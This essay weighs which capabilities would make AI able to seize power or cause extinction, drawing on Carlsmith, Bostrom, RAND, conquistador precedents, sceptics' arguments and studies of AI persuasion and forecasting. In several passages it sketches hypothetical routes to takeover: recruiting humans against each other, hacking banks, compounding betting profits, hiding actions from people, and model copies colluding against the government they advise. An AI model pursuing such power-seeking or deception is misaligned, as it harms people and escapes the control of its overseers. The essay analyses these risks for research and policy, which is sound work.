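In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concentrates on systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith deliberately leaves the list of tasks open, but *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his argument, gives scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion as examples. The second is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power. A chess program plans, but its model of the world includes nothing that corresponds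 to owning a bank account, so it lacks strategic awareness.

Carlsmith also lets many smaller systems working together count as one "system", so a team of specialists could qualify. He notes that the tasks that bring power can change dramatically as society and technology change, so his definition would have come to include hacking even if no one had foreseen it.

The last list comes from RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work on national security. Its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed and led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then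 tried to disprove it. They concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any of four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support.

| List | What the system needs | Compared with | What the list omits |
|---|---|---|---|
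| Bostrom | Self-improvement, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, earning money | The rest of civilization combined | Keeping machines running without human workers |
| Carlsmith | Superiority at some tasks that bring power, planning, an understanding of how power works | The best humans | Any fixed set of tasks |
| benwr | Predicting the world and people, social skills, planning and gathering resources over years | The best groups of humans | Hacking, research and other technical skills |
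| RAND | The objective of extinction, control of physical systems, persuading people to help and hide it, surviving without them | No human standard | The skills that would win control of those systems |

None of the four lists includes anything like novel-writing. Persuasion is the only ability that all four mention, though Carlsmith gives it as an example, not a requirement. Planning is on every list except that of the RAND team, which seems to take it for granted. Only Bostrom's list names hacking, which is surprising because AI has made some of its most worrying progress there.

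The writers disagree partly because they had different outcomes in mind. The RAND team considered only human extinction, which is much harder to bring about than control over humans. According to Vermeer, even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To reach the survivors, an AI would have to keep working after society collapsed. A system that aimed only to rule could leave human engineers at the power stations and threaten or pay them. Extinction is also a goal rather than an ability. Carlsmith discusses whether AI would seek power separately from what it could do, and this separation is clearer because a system may change its goals without gaining any skill.

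The lists also differ in how much a missing item matters. In the RAND analysis, a single missing item is enough to stop the plan. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the report's pathogen scenario also requires the AI to acquire, design, process, weaponize and deploy the pathogens. A gap matters less on Bostrom's list, because he expects some abilities to produce others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, might use that ability to build the social skills it lacked. Someone using Bostrom's list who finds a gap in a system therefore still has to check whether the system could fill it.

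A single ability could also be less useful than it looks, because opponents can change the conditions it depends on. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that did nothing but trade shares and gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one trader become that dominant, and would make people trade in person and sign paperwork. That seems right if people notice in time and can agree to act, which an AI that could also persuade and plan would try to prevent.

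The standards differ even more than the abilities do. An AI meets Carlsmith's standard if it can outwit every individual spy, benwr's if it can also outwit the CIA, and Bostrom's only if it can outwit all the world's governments working together. Carlsmith can use the lowest standard because he asks what power-seeking systems could do in aggregate, and a thousand of them might manage what one could not.

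The more abilities a takeover requires, the closer this view comes to the broad one. Suppose humans have 100 abilities, AI surpasses humans at them in random order, and a takeover requires k of them. On average, the last of the k arrives in position 101k/(k + 1), which is about 76th if three are required and 87th if six are. By the time AI had all six, it would typically beat humans at most other things too, but it would still trail them at about 13, which could easily include novel-writing. The order won't really be random. If companies work hardest on planning, coding and research because these earn the most money, a dangerous system could arrive with many more gaps.

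### Definitions by outcome

Anyone who finds these lists too uncertain can define a dangerous system directly by what it could do to the world. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines an AI system or technology as "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if all its members agreed to try. Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that would remain useful even if the methods of building AI changed. A swarm of fairly stupid machines that copied themselves faster than anyone could destroy them would qualify. A system that changed the world in ways people liked could also qualify, because the definition covers only the size of the change and whether humans could stop or reverse it.

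Some people on LessWrong have suggested "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that is overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole and could out-think it strategically. They wanted a new term for this partly because AI companies and journalists have begun to use "superintelligence" for systems that are merely better than people at some things. Others objected that an AI doesn't have to be enormously intelligent to overwhelm people, because its success also depends on how well people defend themselves. One alternative was "takeover-capable AI".

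The objection applies to every definition by outcome. Suppose the same AI system exists in two worlds. In the first, banks repair their software promptly and laboratories check who is ordering dangerous DNA. In the second, they do neither. The system might be able to take over only the second world, so it would be takeover-capable only there. A government could turn a safe system into a dangerous one by cutting its cybersecurity budget. This is odd if "superhuman" is meant to describe a mind, but it's accurate about risk, and it means officials can work on the defences as well as on the AI.

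A more practical difficulty, which MIRI also faced, is that regulators cannot safely test whether an AI would win power. They have to predict it from the abilities they can measure, so they still need a list of abilities and a threat model that explains how those abilities would lead to power.

She also has to decide what counts as one system. If many copies of a harmless model can coordinate, they may be able to do what a prepotent system does, so it makes more sense to assess them together. A model that people can control today might also be able to build one that they can't. The first model would not itself be overwhelming, and the right precaution would be to keep it away from the computing power it needs to build its successor.

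### Humans and other animals

The most cited precedent is the rise of humans. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. In his later book of the same title, he adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Humans dominate gorillas, which are stronger, and dogs, which have a better sense of smell. This supports the claim that a species can dominate without being best at everything. But strength and smell aren't cognitive tasks in the ordinary sense, and humans easily beat gorillas at most tasks that are. The precedent therefore fits the broad definition just as well as the narrow one. A species that came to rule the others with human cunning but an otherwise gorilla-like mind would be better evidence for the narrow view,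 but no such species exists.

It is also unclear how much of humanity's power came from intelligence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, points out that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom says that a supercomputer might compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if the right comparison is between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but doesn't control what mice do.

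The reading-group notes raise another possibility, that humans became powerful because they were better at storing and passing on information. One reader argued that a human of 20,000 years ago was closer in capabilities to a chimpanzee than to a modern person with the internet. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both arguments are plausible, and together they suggest that intelligence gave early humans an advantage, which culture then multiplied over thousands of years. If so, all four lists omit one of the abilities that mattered most in the only real precedent. AI may be very good at it, because a developer can take minutes to copy everything a model has learned, while each human child has to start again.

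### Three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, looks for human precedents in three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for tiny, distant Portugal, usually had about a thousand European soldiers.

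In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explained that he was arguing against a simplistic model of military takeovers, in which whoever wants to take over the world needs more power than everyone else put together. Cortés had far less. Native allies made up about 98% of the army with which he fought the Aztecs, because many of the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects already hated them. If the precedent carries over to AI, Bostrom's standard of exceeding the rest of civilization combined is too high, and an AI could win with much less power by recruiting some humans against others.

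The obvious objection is that the conquests depended on disease. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the final siege, and an epidemic had helped to start a civil war among the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's success, so it can't have been essential. But Afonso's case is the least like a takeover. Kokotajlo notes that Afonso had more reinforcements and support from home than the other two, and Afonso captured ports without trying to rule India or China. He also never quite completed his plan. Kokotajlo says he had done so by 1513, but his attack on Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515.

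A second doubt is whether the Europeans won by strategy or by having better equipment. The Aztecs had no steel and no horses. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, written before he had studied the history closely, Kokotajlo guessed that guns had mattered less to Cortés than steel armour, horses and steel weapons, though he put only 20% on having the order exactly right. He later read several history books and said his overall opinion had not changed. If equipment was decisive, the conquests are better evidence about armies with better weapons than about agents with better plans, and they are less relevant to AI unless it also has better technology.

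These are also three famous successes, and expeditions that failed are easier to forget. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida with the same sort of weapons and horses that Cortés had, and only four of them survived. Estimating how often a small, well-equipped group defeats a large society requires counting such failures too. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to have made such a count. He stresses that he isn't a historian and that the case studies don't prove anything about AI.

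The conquests have a more basic limitation as evidence about which abilities an AI would need to gain power. Cortés had gaps, such as needing interpreters to speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, but he had the full range of ordinary human abilities. The conquests therefore show that a small group with a few advantages can sometimes defeat a much larger one, but not whether a system far below human level at many things could do the same.

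### Objections to the strategic standard

Readers of the LessWrong post raised several objections to the idea of strategically superhuman agents, and benwr answered some of them.

One reader pointed out that humans will have AI too. Genewein and colleagues fix their standard with a 2010 cut-off, but benwr's post has no such cut-off, so perhaps no agent would ever meet benwr's standard, however powerful AI became. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, similarly says that a rogue agent's chances depend mostly on its abilities relative to everyone else's. benwr doesn't object to a moving standard, since human strategic ability has always changed, for instance when crowdfunding gave groups a new way to coordinate.

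The reader replied that in that case, the most obvious way out is to keep humans permanently ahead. benwr agrees that this is possible in principle but doesn't expect it to work, because most things that make humans better at strategy are also available to AI. If a forecasting program helps a government, an agent can run a similar one. The exceptions are improvements to humans themselves, such as brain-computer implants or children with genetically enhanced intelligence. But benwr overlooks that people can refuse to share. A government can keep its best tools on computers that the agent can't reach, and it has courts, police and tax revenue, which an agent can't simply copy. Whether that is enough depends on how well the government guards its computers, and so partly on how good the agent is at hacking.

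benwr concedes in the post that "strategically superhuman" is as vague as "AGI". He or she would like to make the term crisper, but thinks it is already closer to the heart of the problem. This is fair to a point, since the question of whether an AI could outmanoeuvre the best political parties and companies is at least about the danger. But predicting people well may require knowing about nearly everything they do, including what they find funny and what they read. If strategy depends on such broad knowledge, a strategically superhuman agent would have to be broadly capable, and the two views would apply to many of the same systems.

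The hardest objection concerns resources. One reader imagined a small agent on a laptop, with its own goals and no special limits on what it can do. Without much money, it achieves nothing, and humanity hasn't lost. benwr replied that such an agent wouldn't be strategically superhuman, because the definition covers strategic action in the agent's actual situation. An agent on a laptop would qualify only if it had the resources to act as effectively as the most capable groups of humans. An agent sealed inside a perfect simulation, unable to affect the outside world, would have no strategic power, however well it reasoned.

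The reply defends the definition but has two drawbacks. The same model could be strategically superhuman with access to a company's bank accounts and not without it, so no test of skill alone could show whether a model meets the definition. The reply also makes the central claim less surprising, because an agent that can already act more effectively than the best groups of humans is dangerous almost by definition. The reader was still not convinced that even those groups are very powerful without many resources, although he accepted that a system with better strategy than humans and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage. The factual question is how an agent with excellent strategy but only a laptop and very little money would get $10 billion, and whether people would notice it doing so.

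## The view that skill at these tasks brings little extra power

An AI agent running on a laptop might try to make $10 billion by forecasting prices better than other traders, or by talking rich people out of their money. Some sceptics doubt it would get far. They think the best humans, with good tools, already forecast and persuade nearly as well as anything could, or that doing these things better brings much less control than people worried about AI takeover assume. If they are right, a system could beat every human at strategy and persuasion without becoming much of a threat, whether or not it could also write novels.

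### Why a cleverer agent might not win

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set out their version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They too distinguish power from intelligence, and they think power is what matters for risk. In their view, humans are powerful because they use tools, and AI is one of those tools. They therefore think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system is more intelligent than those people.

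Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where programs left humans far behind long ago. They predict, for example, that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

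Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a much cleverer system would still need a bank to open an account for it and a power company to let it run a power station. They think such limits both do and should exist, so their argument is partly advice about what people should withhold from AI. The argument is less reassuring if a system can get around these limits, such as by hacking into the bank.

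In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields, and they expect it to surpass them at hacking. But they expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer. A weather model that needs a supercomputer easily beats a rule of thumb for the day after tomorrow, but three months ahead it does hardly better than the seasonal average, and a model ten times as powerful wouldn't help much. They think companies and countries are similarly hard to predict over several years, because so many people react to one another. An elaborate plan with an answer to every move a rival might make, which they call "three-dimensional chess", would soon run into something nobody had foreseen.

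They imagine two competing companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be extremely useful and the AI chief executive to add little, if anything. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and its human boss could check whether market share rose. The AI-run company's board would have to follow a strategy that nobody could explain or check for years. They therefore argue that the contest that matters is between AI with long-term goals and humans helped by AI with short-term goals.

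As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. The average chief executive of a company with at least 250 employees had scored higher than roughly 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%, although the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information-processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, the average chief executive of a company with 10 to 24 employees had scored higher than only about 66% of men, so people who run larger companies do tend to score higher. The data also can't show what would happen far above the human range.

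A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. The objection is fair, but the AI would also have to recognise in advance that the plan would work, and Barak and Edelman think noise prevents this.

Katja Grace, who wrote the list of counterarguments that AI Impacts published in 2022, doubts that AI systems would gain control even if they really were superior to humans. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever scientist, working on it. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty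 also help people gain power, and AI systems start with little of any of these. Even if a company's AI wrote the best advertisements in the world, the company's owners would collect the money.

Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, and she describes one way her argument could fail. AI systems that cannot vote or own property might be so persuasive that people would willingly give them power. So even on her view, it matters how much better than humans AI can become at persuasion.

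### How much room there is above the best humans

Grace uses "headroom" to mean how far performance at a task can improve beyond the human level. Noughts and crosses has none, but chess has a lot. When a computer first beat the world champion, it would have lost its lead by giving up a single pawn. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, programs can now give the best humans a head start worth 2.4 pawns, and they may not have reached the limit.

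Forecasting is different because some of the error comes from chance. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a probability p given everything that anyone could find out, and a forecaster gives it a probability q, the average score is:

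p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill can reduce only the part of a forecaster's Brier score that comes from error. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.21 + 0.1² = 0.22. Eliminating that ten-point error would improve the score by less than 5%. A perfect forecaster therefore scores only slightly better than a competent one, whereas a chess player who is slightly better than an opponent at every move wins most of the games.

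Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that trained human forecasters are already close to this irreducible error. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology doesn't matter here, because forecasters use polls, data and computers, which have improved enormously since then. They added that the irreducible error isn't fixed, since better polling makes elections easier to predict. But this concession weakens their case, because p depends on what anyone could find out. If an AI can quickly read ten thousand local newspapers, it may be able to replace a 70% chance with a 90% one, which would lower the irreducible part of the average score from 0.21 to 0.09.

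The remaining room for improvement also varies by subject. In professional sport, prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat a coin-flip guess by only about 0.04 Brier points, partly because leagues try to keep their teams evenly matched. Professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a coin-flip guess by 0.13 points, mostly on geopolitical questions.

Alexander made three rough guesses at the limit of AI forecasting skill, on a scale where the average human scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. AI would reach 56 if it improved on the best humans by as much as prediction markets once improved on simple statistics, and 65 if it improved on them by as much as the forecasting team Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments). An analogy with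 chess gave him 85. He then imagined a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On average, the three AIs would give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

He calls much of this napkin maths, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. But they show that the two sides may disagree less about the facts than it seems. Alexander thought it about 70% likely that AI would go far beyond top humans, but he found even a gain of four points exciting, while Narayanan and Kapoor might not count that gain as meaningful.

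### Champion debaters against AI

Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence would help much with manipulating people, since even a very clever person struggles to talk a dog into giving up a bone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim on humans in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

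In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

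| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | Lead of AI over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, but AI was still 4.1 points ahead, and their improvement was too small to rule out chance. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

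AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

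This result poses a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor think computers rarely have the speed advantage in real-world tasks that they have in chess, but speed seems to have been decisive here. However, a human with an AI tool could presumably paste in long replies too, and the experiment disabled pasting to keep AI text out. It therefore tested trained individuals without tools, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams that have them. The strategic standard in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* is to be better than the best groups, so testing it would also require a comparison with something like a whole campaign office.

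The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again asked people from the first three experiments for their opinions. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable four and a half months later.

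### Was this persuasion against self-interest?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have been falsified or soon will be. That goes too far for persuasion, where the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interest. Someone who changes their mind about a policy usually hasn't done that. Giving away money comes closer, but the sum was at most a pound, people had only just received it, and someone who gives it to a children's charity may think it well spent. Persuading a bank clerk to approve a transfer that could get her fired would be a much better test, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try anything like it. They list candidate choice and large donations among the things still to study.

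However, the experiment suggests that self-interest protects people less than the prediction implies, because people could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster usually believes she is protecting them, so she acts against her interest without being persuaded to in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have in mind.

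An AI that wanted power might not need to persuade anyone to act against their interest. It could offer people help against someone they already disliked, as Cortés did, or it could pay them. It could gather allies in these ways without proving the prediction wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out other limits. Their AI talked to strangers in paid surveys, and it might do worse against a friend or doctor people already trust. An AI also has to reach its targets, and few people will spend 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger. Still, the broader idea that nothing can persuade much better than trained humans now looks wrong, at least for short text conversations.

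### AI against expert forecasters

The evidence on forecasting has changed quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

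Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the July finding. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research has found that teams beat individuals. Comparing AI with such teams would be close to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction about.

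Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast had fluctuated below 90%. The cut happened, but one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who simply rounded a high probability up to 100% would also have been right.

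The Metaculus Cup doesn't settle the matter either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes tournament results like these as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But in 2025 the forecaster thought AI could not compete with the best humans, and he has since changed his mind. He used to believe forecasting depended on a feel for how things tend to go, which people get from living. He now thinks human forecasters often rely on judgement because they have no time for proper analysis. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

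This supports the suspicion that human forecasters miss usable information, but it doesn't show how much. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been roughly right about the limit if AI levels off slightly above the best humans, and wrong if its lead keeps growing over the next year or two. So far AI has matched expert individuals on some kinds of question, but no one seems to have shown that it meaningfully beats a well-equipped team that discusses its forecasts.

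A strategist also needs conditional forecasts. Before spending money on a political campaign, an agent has to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters. A system could therefore win the Metaculus Cup and still be poor at choosing between plans.

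### Small advantages, many times over

Even if the sceptics are right about headroom, a small advantage can be worth a lot to an agent that uses it often. Suppose the agent on the laptop starts with $1,000, finds bets at even odds, wins 55% of them and stakes a tenth of its money each time. Each win multiplies its money by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9, so after 1,000 bets, 550 of them wins, it has about $150,000. An agent that staked the same share but won only half its bets would have about $7. If the first agent could keep this up, it would have its $10 billion after about 3,200 bets.

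On a smaller scale, one of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. According to Hindustan Times, that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical system would earn. FutureSearch, a rival company whose AI bets where its forecasts differ from the market's prices, had made 6% on $100,000 since June.

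The agent's run would end well before 3,200 bets, because the last bets would require stakes of about $1 billion each, and nobody would take the other side at even odds. Competitors are likely to stop it sooner. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that once AI forecasters surpass humans, everyone in the market will use one and easy profits will disappear. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, also expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. An AI that wins 55% of its bets against humans could not keep up that rate once every serious trader had one like it.

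The same reply applies outside finance. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing equally incredible virtual defence lawyers, so that trials come out much as before. Barak and Edelman expect the people who defend computer networks to use AI too, perhaps to write software that is mathematically proven to be secure. This reply matters most for hacking, because the sceptics' arguments about noise and irreducible error hardly apply there. Whether software has a flaw isn't a matter of chance, and an intruder can exploit one without predicting the next ten years.

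AI protects an agent's rivals only if it's about as good as the agent and they have it in time. Alexander reports that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the best specialised forecasters. Six months is long enough to get rich in a market, but a bank or government that loses ground for six months can usually recover. It might not recover if the agent used its lead to take something the agent could keep, such as control of the bank's computers. Veselovsky worries that Russia or China might have better systems. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides of a contest have the best AI, the company that supplies it could influence the result by deciding what its models will argue for.

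Barak and Edelman's argument also assumes that the AI helping humans is on their side. They think developers can build powerful AI with only short-term goals, and that such systems could watch over other AI systems. But if a government's AI advisers and the agent it is trying to stop run on copies of the same model, and those copies share a goal that conflicts with the government's, adding more advisers would weaken the government.

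## Whether abilities improve together, with novel-writing as the test case

Whether an AI could stay excellent at one thing and poor at another for long is a separate question from how much hacking or forecasting is worth. If all abilities improve together, a system that met the narrow definition of "superhuman" would soon meet the broad one too. Otherwise, it could be dangerous years before it beat humans at everything.

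Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar point about AGI. AI's abilities have turned out to be so uneven that she thinks it is likely to meet different definitions of AGI at very different times. It once seemed possible that AI would progress smoothly, say from a preschooler's level to a PhD graduate's, and meet every definition at roughly the same time. Serious people have claimed several times since April 2025 that AGI has arrived, while others still put it at least a decade away.

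Novel-writing is a good test case because it seems to have little to do with hacking, yet people often mention it when they describe very powerful AI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined a system that could prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software and "write extremely good novels". The imaginary System A would fall short of his description because it writes poor fiction.

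### One ability behind many scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability lies behind all the scores. The simplest version of his model is:

score = loading × general ability + task-specific part

A task's loading measures how strongly it depends on general ability. Suppose an AI model's general ability is 2 standard deviations above the average model's, and hacking has a loading of 0.9 and novel-writing a loading of 0.3. General ability then adds 1.8 to the model's hacking score and 0.6 to its novel-writing score. The task-specific part of each score covers everything else, such as extra practice on code. If the task-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. Hacking and novel-writing would have a correlation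 of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while two tasks with loadings of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81.

Even if every loading is high, AI can pass humans at different abilities at very different times. A high correlation means that models that are better at hacking also tend to be better at writing novels, but it doesn't measure how good humans are at either. Suppose both skills depend entirely on general ability, which rises by one point a year. If AI matches the best hackers at 5 points and the best novelists at 9, it passes the hackers four years before the novelists, even though the two skills are perfectly correlated. For AI to meet both definitions at about the same time, the human levels have to be close together on the scale of general ability, or AI has to cross the distance between them quickly.

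A general factor makes the later skills likely to arrive without special effort. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that within a family of similar models, general ability rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient methods, grows about tenfold a year. If matching the best novelists took a thousand times as much effective computing power as matching the best hackers, and both skills kept following general ability, AI would match the novelists about three years after the hackers, even if no company cared about fiction. Without a general factor, AI might not match the novelists until somebody paid to develop that skill.

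### What the test scores show

Ruan and his colleagues compared the scores of 77 openly available language models on eight tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming, among other things. The weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first principal component, accounted for nearly 80% of that variation. In the one-factor model, that corresponds to a typical loading of about 0.9. Two more components, one weighted towards mathematics and programming and the other mostly towards programming, brought the total to about 97%.

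Those models are old now, but newer ones give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) reported 79.4% for a set of frontier models, and no second component was larger than one would expect by chance. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%, so a single factor seems to explain more of the variation among AI models than among people.

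Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a weaker pattern across a wider set of tests. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variation in scores on 39 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The institute also compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks. The typical correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 if they covered the same subject and 0.68 if they didn't. The lower figure is more relevant to novels and hacking, though both may be slightly too high, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

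Abilities can also correlate for reasons other than general intelligence. If children aged five to fifteen take reading, running and spelling tests, their scores will correlate strongly because the older children do better at all three. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size has a similar effect among language models. The dominant factor in his data appeared to be a proxy for model scale, and it disappeared when he included scale separately in his statistical model. That weakens the claim that the factor measures a distinct mental ability, but it matters less for forecasts, because abilities will still rise together if companies keep building larger models and scale improves everything.

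Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked how much of the correlation between test scores came from later models being better. Across 19 models and five tests, the first component captured 90% of the variation. It still captured 77% after he removed the trend over time. So models that were unusually good for their date at one test tended to be unusually good at the others too. This is better evidence for a general ability than the raw correlation.

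Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening. On four tests, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. But the later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a decline. The 79.4% from August 2026 does not suggest a collapse either, although it comes from different tests.

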